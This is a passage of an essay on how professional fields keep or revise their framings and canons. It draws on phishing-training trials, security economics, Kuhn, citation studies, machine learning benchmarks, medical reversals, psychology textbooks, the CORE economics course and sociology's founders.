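Suppose an attacker sends one email to all 20,000 employees of an organisation, and 10 per cent of them would normally click. A reduction of 1.7 percentage points prevents about 340 clicks, which helps, but about 1,660 people still click, and the attacker may need only one of them. In the trial, 56 per cent of employees clicked on at least one email within the eight months.

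The training had little chance to work. Employees saw it only if they clicked, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but the exercise may not be the cause, because people who finish one may be more careful than people who close it. The trial therefore gives a good estimate of what such a programme achieves in an ordinary workplace, but a poor estimate of how much the training could help someone who paid attention.

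Ho and colleagues also looked at the general security course that all employees had to take annually. People who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than people who had taken it long before. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because everyone in it had taken the course at some point. But earlier studies found that what people learn in such courses fades within months, so if the course had helped much, recent participants should have done better.

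Older research on phishing training was more favourable, but much of it came from laboratory exercises, or from organisations that saw the click rate fall without having a control group. As the table shows, a fall from 30 to 10 per cent could mean that the later emails were less tempting. Trials with a control group have been less favourable. One followed about 14,000 employees of another large organisation for 15 months and found that people who received training after a click did slightly worse than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, training did no better than emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing again.

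Training continues partly because organisations need it to satisfy regulators and insurers. The US health department recommends annual courses and monthly phishing simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations. NIST's 2025 guideline also requires federal agencies to have their staff log in with methods that resist phishing, which passwords do not. These methods protect people who were in a hurry and did not look closely at the email.

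### The economic framing

The economic framing puts less of the blame on users or engineers. In December 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told a security conference that bad incentives caused insecurity at least as much as bad technology did. His paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, used cash machines as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

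Anderson's rule is to expect trouble when the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer if it fails. This explains some things that technical accounts leave out. A computer owner might pay $100 for software to keep attackers out, but would hardly pay $1 to stop them from using the computer to attack Amazon. Microsoft made Windows convenient for software developers, even when that made it less secure, because it needed their programs to win customers from its rivals. The Common Criteria had a similar weakness, because vendors paid the commercial laboratories that evaluated their products. Under the Orange Book, a government centre had done the evaluations.

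Another idea Anderson borrowed from economics helps explain the demand for credentials. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who picks at random should pay no more than $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000. An employer who can't tell good security staff from bad has a similar problem. A certificate is one solution, but it works only if good candidates find it much easier to obtain than bad ones do. A multiple-choice exam that candidates can pass by memorising a study guide may not separate them well enough.

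Unlike the criticism of password rules, this framing caught on quickly. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that the December 2001 talk, which grew out of conversations with the economist Hal Varian, drew about 17 listeners. Anderson had been puzzled for years that British banks spent more than American ones and got worse results. Varian recognised this as a textbook case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the loss. They organised the first workshop on the subject in June 2002, and attendance doubled the next year. A 2008 report for the European Union's security agency, which Anderson helped to write, recommended a law requiring companies to disclose security breaches, and by 2012 the European Commission had included this in a draft regulation.

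Anderson had helped found the field he was describing, and the adoption of a policy does not prove that it works. But the economists did bring measurement to the argument hackers and vendors had been having since the 1990s about whether to publish security flaws. At the 2004 workshop, Eric Rescorla argued that big programs have so many flaws that publishing and fixing a few would not make up for the extra attacks that publishing causes. Rahul Telang replied that vendors would not fix anything if nobody published. Part of the disagreement depended on whether finding flaws makes software noticeably better over time. Andy Ozment, one of Anderson's students, collected bug reports and concluded in 2005 that it does, which supported the compromise of telling the vendor first and publishing later.

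The economic framing may have spread faster because people had to change less to adopt it. Researchers could start a new workshop without closing an old one, and no administrator had to remove a rule from a checklist. Anderson's attack on a Microsoft plan for new security hardware also helped it spread. Anderson saw the plan as a way to tie customers more closely to Windows, and the attack became so widely known that a senior Microsoft executive flew from the company's headquarters to debate it.

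### Skills in a time of AI bug-finding

Anderson's 2001 paper also contains a simple model that has become more relevant in 2026, when AI finds software flaws faster than people fix them. In the model, a program has a million flaws. In one year a lone attacker finds one, while a government defender with far greater resources finds 100,000. The defender has found a tenth of the flaws, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. Anderson added that the vendor would by then have tired of the defender's reports and stopped reading them.

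Now suppose that AI lets both sides do a hundred times as much testing. If each year of testing at the defender's original rate would independently find a tenth of the flaws, a hundred such years would find 1 − 0.9^100 of them, or more than 99.99 per cent. The attacker finds about 100 flaws, and the defender almost certainly knows about all of them. The defender must then get a million flaws repaired, and the repairs installed, before the attacker uses any of the 100. Real flaws are not all equally easy to find, and the two sides may not have equally good AI, but the calculation shows how more testing could move the difficulty from finding flaws to fixing them.

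A fixed list of skills works badly when the job changes in this way. ISC2 revises its exams slowly, and the certified people it surveys will describe the work as it was before AI took over much of the searching for flaws. An exam written today might need more questions on choosing which of several thousand reported flaws to fix first, or on persuading a hospital to shut down a machine for an update. Some older knowledge will remain useful, since someone who does not understand buffer overflows will struggle to judge whether an AI system's report of one is serious.

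Hackers used to show their skill without exams by posting working attacks to Bugtraq, but a working attack is much weaker evidence of skill if an AI system may have written it. Employers may therefore rely more on certificates, even as the exams behind them fall further out of date.

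## How does teaching keep a framing in place?

ISC2 can update an old exam by replacing some questions. A mistaken framing is harder to correct, because the people who would have to notice the mistake learned the subject through that framing. The best-known account of this comes from the history of science, and it treats narrow training as both a source of progress and a danger.

### What textbooks leave out

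In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that a mature science works within a paradigm, a set of shared achievements that settles which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. A paradigm always includes a problem framing, along with theories and methods. Scientists occasionally replace one paradigm with another, as chemists did when they accepted Lavoisier's chemistry. Textbook authors then rewrite their books, and in Kuhn's view the new books hide that the field ever had a choice.

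Textbook authors can mislead students without meaning to. They want to teach current knowledge quickly, so they mention only the parts of earlier work that look like contributions to it. Chemistry textbooks, for example, credit Robert Boyle with the definition of a chemical element. According to Kuhn, Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition in order to argue that no such thing as an element exists. Newton similarly credited Galileo with discovering how a constant force of gravity makes bodies fall, although Galileo rarely mentioned forces when discussing falling bodies. Students conclude that earlier scientists worked on today's problems and partly solved them. They don't learn that those scientists were asking different questions, or why the field stopped asking them.

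Students also absorb a framing through exercises, in which they use a solved problem as a template for similar ones. Kuhn came to call these solved problems exemplars, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn compares scientific training to learning to read a contour map, on which a student sees lines and a cartographer sees terrain. A term of exercises on Bell and LaPadula's rules could likewise change how a security student sees a system.

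Kuhn thought that history, philosophy and the social sciences differed from the sciences because even their introductory courses include original works by people who disagreed with one another, so students have to judge between rival answers for themselves. Science students rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work, which Kuhn calls "a narrow and rigid education". But a field without textbooks can still teach narrowly. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn notes that famous classics played a similar role before textbooks became popular in the early nineteenth century.

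### Why a shared framing also helps

Kuhn considered this narrow education "immensely effective". Scientists who agree on a framing can stop arguing about first principles, concentrate on details, and build on one another's results. When a field has competing schools, each may make progress by its own standards, but outsiders find it hard to see overall progress because the schools keep questioning one another's foundations.

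A shared framing can also keep people working on a good idea while the evidence is still against it. John Dalton's atomic theory implied that, for the same weight of copper, one copper oxide should contain twice as much oxygen as the other. Joseph Proust, a fine experimenter, had measured a ratio of only 1.47 to 1. Chemists accepted the theory anyway and spent almost another generation improving their measurements until the results matched it. If they had insisted on good data first, they might have dropped a theory that was largely right.

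In Kuhn's view, rigid training even helps a field discover its mistakes, because people who know exactly what to expect notice when something goes wrong. Most of them are poorly prepared to find a new approach. But the field can still change within a generation if someone, usually young or new to the subject, proposes one. Later historians have found scientific change less sudden and less complete than Kuhn described, so a generation is only a rough guide.

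### A model of newcomers who copy

Copying alone can preserve a framing, as a small hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a field starts with two people, one holding framing A and the other framing B. Each newcomer picks a teacher at random from everyone already in the field and permanently adopts that teacher's framing. The probability that a newcomer adopts A therefore equals the share of people in the field who already hold it. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

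The chance that the first three newcomers all take A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The chances that exactly two, one or none of them take A are also 1/4 each. This pattern holds as the field grows, so when it has 100 members, A is equally likely to have any number of adherents from 1 to 99. Each field's split eventually settles, but all long-run splits are equally likely.

If the first three newcomers do take A, then A has four adherents and B has one. The chance that A's long-run share falls below x is then x^4, so the chance that it falls below one half is (1/2)^4, or 1/16. A therefore keeps its majority in about 94 per cent of such fields, although nothing in the model makes A better than B. If newcomers tossed a coin instead of copying a teacher, those first three choices would hardly matter once the field had a few hundred members, and the shares would settle near one half.

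Suppose that B is better, and that a fraction e of newcomers examine the evidence and choose B, while the rest still copy a teacher. When the field grows by 1 per cent, the number of people who hold A grows on average by only (1 − e) per cent, so A's share falls by about e per cent. Over time, A's share falls roughly as n^(−e), where n is the number of people in the field, so it halves when the field has grown by a factor of 2^(1/e). The table gives the results and the time this halving would take in a field that doubles every three years.

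| Fraction of newcomers who choose on evidence (e) | Growth needed to halve A's share | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024-fold | 30 years |
| 0.25 | 16-fold | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 6 years |
| 1 | 2-fold | 3 years |

If four of the five people in a field hold A and e is 0.1, the field would have to grow to more than 5,000 people before A's share fell from 80 to 40 per cent. With e at 0.5, it would have to grow to only about 20. If Kuhn is right that textbooks conceal the alternatives, ordinary training keeps e small.

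The model leaves out several things that would speed up the change. People leave a field and take their framings with them. With e at 0.1, if a tenth of the members left each year and the field still doubled every three years, A's share would halve in about 21 years instead of 30. Members can also change their minds, and teachers can rewrite a syllabus. If every newcomer took the same course and its teachers switched to B, the last row of the table would apply, and A's share would halve each time the field doubled. But the same course could have given everyone framing A in the first place.

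### Large fields and their most-cited papers

In the model, each newcomer changes the balance less as the field grows. Citation rankings also tend to change less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. For each subject, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers every year and correlated each ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The typical correlation was 0.25 for a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000.

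The most-cited papers also received a larger share of citations as fields grew. The top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when they published 100,000. In the largest fields, yearly citations to the most-cited papers did not fall on average from one year to the next, while citations to papers just outside the top 1 per cent fell by about 17 per cent.

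Chu and Evans suggest two causes. Readers and reviewers with too much to read judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, so authors present their work as an extension of those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, and when they arrive too quickly, none gets enough. How quickly successful papers became famous fits this explanation. In a field of 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent typically took nine years, long enough for readers to find it gradually through other papers' references. In a field of 100,000, it typically took less than a year, which suggests that papers rarely rose by gradual discovery.

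Teaching may contribute too. Chu and Evans mention reading lists and syllabi as ways established scholars pass on their view of a field, but they did not measure the effect of either. One of their results suggests that training is not the main cause. If scholars kept the citation habits they learned as students, the size of the field when they entered it should matter most to what they cite. It did matter, but the size of the field when they wrote a given paper mattered much more. Even veterans who had trained in a small field cited the famous papers more often once the field was large.

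The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Chu and Evans acknowledge in the paper's *Supplementary Information* that a field might first settle on a fruitful canon and then grow because of it. A field can also keep citing the same papers without keeping the same framing. The paper that has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way to measure tiny quantities of protein. Biologists can cite it for the method while disagreeing about almost everything else.

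### Eminent scientists and outsiders

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. An algorithm compared titles, abstracts and keywords to find the papers closest in topic to each scientist's recent work, producing 3,076 narrow subfields. The paper compared these with 31,142 subfields in which similar scientists were still alive. Publication in the two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, so the deaths are a good explanation for the differences that appeared afterwards.

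After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The increase was largest for influential work. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent. Most of the people behind the increase had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used newer research from elsewhere and mostly did not cite the dead scientist's work.

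Few of the eminent scientists could have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged applications for federal research grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter where the remaining researchers formed a close group or had more control over money and publication, but this evidence is only suggestive.

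The study is better evidence about deterrence than about teaching. The newcomers were outsiders to the subfield but not necessarily beginners, so most had presumably trained under another framing and already had different ideas. A better syllabus inside the subfield would not have made them more willing to enter. Something similar happened in security when hackers and economists brought in problems that its courses had neglected, although other people's reputations did little to deter the hackers.

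Planck's remark also implies that older scientists resist new ideas more than young ones do. Azoulay and colleagues point out that earlier tests gave this little support, at least for revolutionary ideas. So a field may not have to wait for a new generation of students. A dominant leader is not always harmful either, because in a young field the shared assumptions that keep outsiders away may also let work accumulate. Azoulay and colleagues' results come only from the life sciences. The newcomers also did not publish more overall, because they wrote less on the topics they had left.

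### Benchmarks and the measure of success

In machine learning, shared tests called benchmarks did much of what Kuhn attributed to textbooks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as a prediction problem, a standard set of data, a way to score the results, and a public ranking of the scores. Researchers who use one can disagree about what intelligence is as long as they agree that a higher score is better.

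*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how this happened through 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers belonged to rival camps with different theories of intelligence and no accepted way to choose between them. In 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between two speech recognition programs, and a statistical model narrowly beat one built from rules. When five more teams joined the next year, the statistical model won decisively, although linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

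For the next 25 years, several families of methods competed on benchmarks. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that ran on graphics chips, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning, the approach behind AlexNet, rose steeply. The number on rival methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. They attribute it partly to careers, because the safest way to publish was to slightly improve the method that already had the best score. Money and computing power also mattered, because deep learning gained more than its rivals from extra data and faster chips, and a few large companies could afford both.

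Koch and Peterson did not study syllabi, so their history cannot show how much students' training added to these pressures. It does show a change in what researchers learned to look for in a paper. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy improves as a program sees more examples. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced these graphs. Such a table shows which method was most accurate, but not whether it needed ten times as much data as the runner-up.

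The field may have converged on deep learning because it worked better, so this narrowing does not prove lock-in. Koch and Peterson themselves credit the monoculture with moving AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence, and progress since 2021, when their history ends, has strengthened that case. Critics still object to the reliance on scores. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should judge work by its ideas, partly because random variation between runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report.

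Benchmarks can also help to overturn a consensus. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a good deal of stigma, and that people began to change their minds only after it achieved striking results on a widely understood benchmark. Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such a benchmark.

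In both 1987 and 2012, however, the contestants accepted the same measure of success. A benchmark can show which method predicts best, but not whether prediction is the right goal.

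## How have other fields revised their canons?

Most fields have no public ranking like the one that helped deep learning win acceptance, so they have to revise what they teach by other means. Medicine, psychology, economics and sociology have all tried, but they differed in what prompted the change and who had the power to make it. The time it took ranged from three years for one cancer drug to several decades for sociology's list of founders.

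### The Flexner report

At the start of the twentieth century, nobody regulated what American medical schools taught, and few states had licensing laws, according to *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine*. The Carnegie Foundation asked Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical training, to inspect the schools. *Demolishing the Myth of the Default Human That Is Killing Black Mothers* recounts that he visited 155 of them in 18 months and used Johns Hopkins as the standard. His 1910 report called for students to learn the basic sciences before and alongside their work with patients. Flexner could not close a school himself, but donors and licensing boards increasingly adopted his standard, and schools that fell short struggled to survive.

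The reform gave American doctors a common scientific training, which medical schools still build on. It also helped close most of the schools that trained Black doctors. Seven were open in 1910, and Flexner recommended keeping two, Howard and Meharry. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his verdict that the other five were "in no position to make any contribution of value" to Black Americans' health. All five had closed by 1923.

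*Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many doctors those five schools might have trained by 2019. It starts each school at its historical average, which ranged from 2.6 graduates a year at Knoxville to 11 at Leonard in North Carolina. It raises that annual number by 0.9 each year, up to a limit of 100. On these assumptions, the five schools would have trained another 27,773 doctors. A faster increase of 1.3 a year, taken from the recent growth of Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta, gives 35,315.

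The lower estimate is less cautious than it looks because it assumes that each small school would have grown as fast as Howard and Meharry combined. Together, those two went from about 100 graduates a year in 1930 to 181 in 2019, which is where the 0.9 comes from. At half that rate, the total would fall to roughly 15,000. Knoxville produced only 26 graduates in its ten years, and the model projects at least 5,678 more.

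Some of the schools might also have failed without Flexner. They were short of money, and enrolment at Black medical schools had been falling since 1906, when the medical colleges' association began to require a high school diploma. Campbell and colleagues therefore repeated their estimate with only the two schools still open in 1912, and got between 10,587 and 13,403 extra doctors. Not all of them would have been Black. In 2019 the Black share at Howard, Meharry and Morehouse was 71 per cent.

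Even so, the loss was probably large. Historically Black schools trained nearly all of the country's Black doctors until the 1960s, because most other schools admitted few Black students or none. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) notes that Black men made up 2.7 per cent of American physicians in 1940 and 2.6 per cent in 2018.

Flexner framed the problem as too many bad schools, so closing the weakest counted as a solution. Someone who framed it as too few doctors for Black patients might have recommended paying to improve the same schools' poor laboratories.

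### Treatments that failed when tested

After Flexner, doctors learned more science, but a treatment can make scientific sense and still not work. In 1992 a group of doctors led from McMaster University in Canada proposed a new basis for teaching medicine, which they called evidence-based medicine. Teachers had often justified a treatment by senior doctors' experience or by an explanation of how the disease worked. The group wanted students to learn to find and judge studies of what happened to patients, above all randomised trials.

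Researchers have since counted how often accepted practices fail such trials. A medical reversal is a practice in use that proves no better than doing less or than what doctors did before. For example, guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the leg. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings developed clots, against 10.5 per cent of those who did not. The stockings also caused harm, with adverse events in 5 per cent of wearers and 1 per cent of the others.

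In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues listed 146 medical reversals from ten years of a single journal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues extended the search to 3,017 randomised trials, published between 2003 and 2017, in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019). They set aside 1,373 trials that tested new practices. Of the remaining 1,644 trials, 415 found that an established practice did not help. The researchers dropped 19 of these because systematic reviews, which pool the available studies, contradicted them.

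The 396 reversals that remained are 13 per cent of all the trials but 24 per cent of the trials of established practices. The 24 per cent can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and editors of leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed 53 per cent of the reversals, and the others had an inconclusive review or none. The rate also varies by speciality. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established cancer practices, or 13 per cent.

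The seller of a treatment has little reason to pay for another trial once doctors are using it. Companies were the sole funders of only 9 per cent of the trials that produced reversals, and 64 per cent had no industry funding. By comparison, industry funds between 35 and 49 per cent of the trials in the main American registry.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues say that doctors abandon practices slowly and with resistance, even after trials disprove them. Change can come sooner when a regulator controls access. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, then withdrew that approval in November 2011 after later evidence showed that the drug did not help patients live longer. No agency has similar control over whether nurses put stockings on stroke patients.

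### Famous experiments in psychology textbooks

Psychologists also have accepted ways to test a claim, and in the 2010s many well-known findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. But textbook authors decide which studies to include, and no regulator can make them remove one. Several surveys suggest that they have been slow to mention criticism of the field's most famous work.

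In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo had young men play guards and prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards became cruel, and Zimbardo concluded that the situation had made them so. Critics have questioned this for decades. One objection is that the guards may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, partly because of their briefing. Another is that people who volunteer for a study of prison life may not be typical.

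*Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks* (Griggs, 2014) checked 13 textbooks for these criticisms. Eleven discussed the experiment. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that five of those contained no criticism and the other six had very little. *The Stanford prison experiment in introductory psychology textbooks* (Bartels, 2015) looked at 14 books and also found minimal coverage of the problems.

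Griggs suggested that textbook authors might be short of space, might not know about the criticisms, or might have accepted Zimbardo's replies to them. The coverage of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments makes the first explanation less convincing. In the early 1960s Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, and many obeyed. Critics began to publish objections in 1964. Griggs and Whitehead's *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments in introductory social psychology textbooks* describes a "Milgram-friendly" trend, in which textbooks from the 1960s to the 1990s came to say little or nothing about these objections. Meanwhile the number of pages on Milgram grew, according to the magazine The Psychologist, so authors had room for the objections. They may have left them out to protect a classic of their own speciality,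 or because they felt that caveats would spoil a good story.

The prison experiment's reputation suffered much more in 2018, when the journalist Ben Blum published a long attack on it. According to The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment*, the debate that followed shook Zimbardo's legacy in a way that decades of quieter criticism had not. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) used the experiment's archives to make a detailed case against it, and complained that most textbook authors had misled their students by ignoring earlier criticism.

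It is harder to say how much textbooks have improved since then. Both surveys of the prison experiment are more than ten years old, and The Psychologist pointed out that another critical survey used editions available in 2012, which authors may have since corrected. A later study by Brown and Ferguson was no more encouraging, judging by PsyPost's headline, *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*. They asked professors which topics textbooks covered badly, and chose eleven to check. They received only 34 replies to 393 requests, probably mostly from professors with complaints. So textbooks may cover these topics unusually badly, and the results may not apply to the rest of an introductory book.

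Textbook authors could keep the Stanford prison experiment as an example of how researchers can influence the behaviour they are studying, instead of repeating Zimbardo's conclusion or leaving the experiment out. According to *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, a University of Melbourne review of Le Texier's book, the original story will probably survive outside the classroom whatever textbook authors decide.

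### A free rival to the economics textbook

After the 2008 financial crisis, many economics students complained that introductory courses had little to do with poverty, inequality, the environment or financial instability, according to the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Students in Chile protested in 2011 about the failings of their lessons, and *Teaching of economics*, a 2017 press article, traces a new course called CORE to those protests. The article also cites a study of 170 courses at seven universities, which found that exams rewarded the ability to "operate a model" more than independent judgment.

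Economists including Oscar Landerretche, Wendy Carlin and Samuel Bowles founded CORE (Curriculum Open-access Resources in Economics) in 2013 (IMF, 2024). Its main textbook, *The Economy*, is free online, while some conventional textbooks cost $300 or more. The book gives much more space to inequality, climate change and innovation than a standard course does.

Bowles and Carlin (2017), in *A new paradigm for the introductory course in economics*, argue that beginners were learning a subject that economists no longer practised. They trace modern economics to three thinkers, John Maynard Keynes, Friedrich Hayek and John Nash, and say that only Keynes's contribution had reached the introductory course. Keynes published his main work in 1936, and about twelve years later Paul Samuelson brought its central idea into the course with a textbook that displaced Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*,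 first published in 1890. CORE's founders hoped to do the same for newer ideas, such as how people act when they have limited information or must guess what others will do. Bowles and Carlin (2020), in *What Students Learn in Economics 101*, note that doctoral programmes already taught these ideas widely.

CORE's textbook spread quickly for a new one. CORE Econ's *The Economy 2.0* reports that 527 institutions in more than 71 countries use the material, and the International Economic Association's *CORE* reports over 165,000 students. These figures come from supporters and don't show what share of economics students use CORE or how many universities have dropped their old textbook. About six years after CORE's launch, the Clark Center still described the textbook by Harvard's Greg Mankiw as one of the dominant ones.

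Critics think CORE changed too little. Mearman, Guizzo and Berger (2018), in *Whither Political Economy?*, compared it with the student movement's demands and called its reforms "relatively minor and superficial". The World Economics Association compared it with the aims of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which started CORE and had set out to transform economics. The association took those aims to include changing the "paradigm" that different branches of economics share, as well as correcting particular errors.

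The two sides disagree about what was wrong with the old course. CORE is a good remedy if the course was out of date, because it gives first-year students ideas that researchers already accept. It doesn't solve the problem if the trouble was that economists taught only one school of thought, because it is a better account of that same school's recent work. Many of the critics want students to study and compare rival schools, such as Marxist or feminist economics, but they haven't agreed on how to teach them. An issue of the Journal of Australian Political Economy (2026) includes a debate over whether to set the schools side by side or integrate them into one course.

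CORE's modest aims and free materials probably helped it spread. A lecturer could adopt it without deciding that mainstream economics was mistaken.

### How sociology acquired its founders

Most introductory textbooks name Karl Marx, Émile Durkheim and Max Weber as the founders of sociology, and say it began as the study of the new industrial society. Connell argued in 1997 that sociologists had put this story together long afterwards. The leading American textbook of 1921 listed 23 representative works of sociology, none of them by Marx or Weber. A 1,000-page reader published three years later contained nothing by any of the three. Connell also found that, of nearly 2,400 reviews in the journal Durkheim edited from 1898 to 1913, only about 28 per cent dealt with recent or contemporary Europe and North America. Far more dealt with ancient, medieval or colonised societies, because early sociologists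 wanted to show how humanity had progressed from "primitive" to advanced.

The First World War made that kind of progress hard to believe in, and by the 1930s American sociologists could not agree on what their subject was. In a 1937 book, Talcott Parsons of Harvard offered a solution, a general theory of social action built from the work of four European writers: Weber, Durkheim, the economist Alfred Marshall and Vilfredo Pareto. Many readers took the book as an account of where sociology came from, though Parsons had not been trying to write a history. After 1945 American universities expanded rapidly and had to train many new sociology teachers. By 1950 translators had put the main texts into English, and editors then collected extracts for students.

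Marshall and Pareto dropped out of sociology's canon, and Marx entered it. Some American textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s had not mentioned Marx. In Connell's account, the radical students of the 1960s wanted to read him, and teachers found him useful for discussing social conflict. Elementary textbooks in the 1970s presented Marx, Durkheim and Weber together as founders. A blog post from the LSE (2024) says Marx entered the canon in the 1940s, but Connell's evidence from textbooks is more detailed. The canon still varies by language, and German-language textbooks published since 1950 discuss Parsons more often than either Durkheim or Marx.

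The latest addition is W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black American scholar who earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1895 and pioneered the use of statistics to study Black life in the United States. White universities would not give him a professorship, and in the early 1900s he could not raise $5,000 a year for research in Atlanta. Two decades later, American social science and social work received $41 million in Rockefeller money over seven years.

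Some sociology textbooks had added Du Bois by the early 1990s, but *Teaching the Veil* (Reyes and Johnson, 2020) credits a later book, Aldon Morris's *The Scholar Denied*, with making sociologists reconsider how they teach theory. *Theory on the other Side of the Veil* (Fillingim and Rucks-Ahidiana, 2021) examined 34 syllabi for American courses on classical theory. Marx, Durkheim and Weber each appeared in more than 90 per cent of the syllabi and together accounted for 300 of the 815 assigned readings. Du Bois appeared in 47 per cent and accounted for 35 readings. Teachers had uploaded these syllabi voluntarily to a shared library, so the sample may not be typical.

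Connell doubted that adding names to the canon would change much, because students would still learn that a few great thinkers had created the subject. Making the canon had removed much of early sociology's open racism from the theory course, but it had also removed the subject of empire and pushed race and gender to the margins. Fillingim and Rucks-Ahidiana would drop the idea of classics and organise the course around questions, such as where capitalism came from and what it did to people, using authors from any period.

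Burawoy (2021), in an article with the same title as Connell's, prefers to rebuild the canon with Du Bois in it. One argument for keeping a canon is that sociologists' subjects and methods differ so much that they may need some common reading to argue with one another. But Albanese, Wolff and Sica (2023), in *The Uses of Classical Theory Today*, compared 217 journal articles with 22 graduate syllabi and found that sociologists make little real use of the classics in their research. Meanwhile, English-language theory textbooks have come to include even the canon's critics. Connell is among the theorists whose share of textbook coverage has grown most since 2010.

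### Is contrary evidence enough?

The table compares the cases, with medicine's two revisions on separate rows.

| What changed | What prompted it | Who could act | Time taken | What replaced the old canon | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training | Uneven, unregulated schools | Donors and licensing boards, after Flexner's report | About 13 years until the last of the five Black schools closed | Science first, then work with patients | Better-funded schools, including two of the seven Black ones |
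| Medical practices | Trials of accepted treatments | Doctors, guideline writers, regulators | Three years for Avastin, often longer | Trials as the main reason to teach a treatment | Some disproved practices |
| Psychology textbooks | Criticism, failed replications, archives | Textbook authors | More than 40 years, and unfinished | Nothing agreed | The famous experiments |
| Introductory economics | Financial crisis, student protest | Individual teachers | Five years from the crisis to CORE | A free course with newer research | The older textbooks and much of the mainstream approach |
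| Sociology's founders | Loss of a shared theory, then new students and critics | Theorists, textbook authors, teachers | About 40 years for the three, longer for Du Bois | Three founders, and increasingly a fourth | Teaching through founders |

Contradictory evidence alone is often not enough to change a field's canon. It has the most effect in medicine, because most doctors now accept that a good trial outranks an expert's opinion, so they can't easily dismiss a negative result. Even there, an independent funder usually had to pay for the trial, and doctors often continued the discredited practice for a while afterwards.

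Psychology fits the idea less well. Five textbooks failed to mention that anyone disagreed with Zimbardo's conclusion from the prison experiment. Some authors may have gone on accepting the conclusion because they found the early criticisms debatable and the strongest evidence came out only in 2018 and 2019, but that doesn't explain why the textbooks omitted the disagreement. Security's password rules likewise lasted for years after researchers had good evidence against them.

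In economics and sociology, people often disagreed about what would count as evidence. No trial can show whether Du Bois belongs among the founders, or whether first-year students should read Marxist economics. The economists who wanted a different course wrote one and made it free, so individual teachers could adopt it without waiting for the whole profession to agree. Sociologists added Marx to their canon when a new generation of students asked for him. These students mattered mainly as an audience, unlike the young researchers in Kuhn's account.

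These cases probably understate the influence of evidence, because critics and historians write about revisions that people fought over, not about an author who reads a new study and quietly corrects a paragraph.

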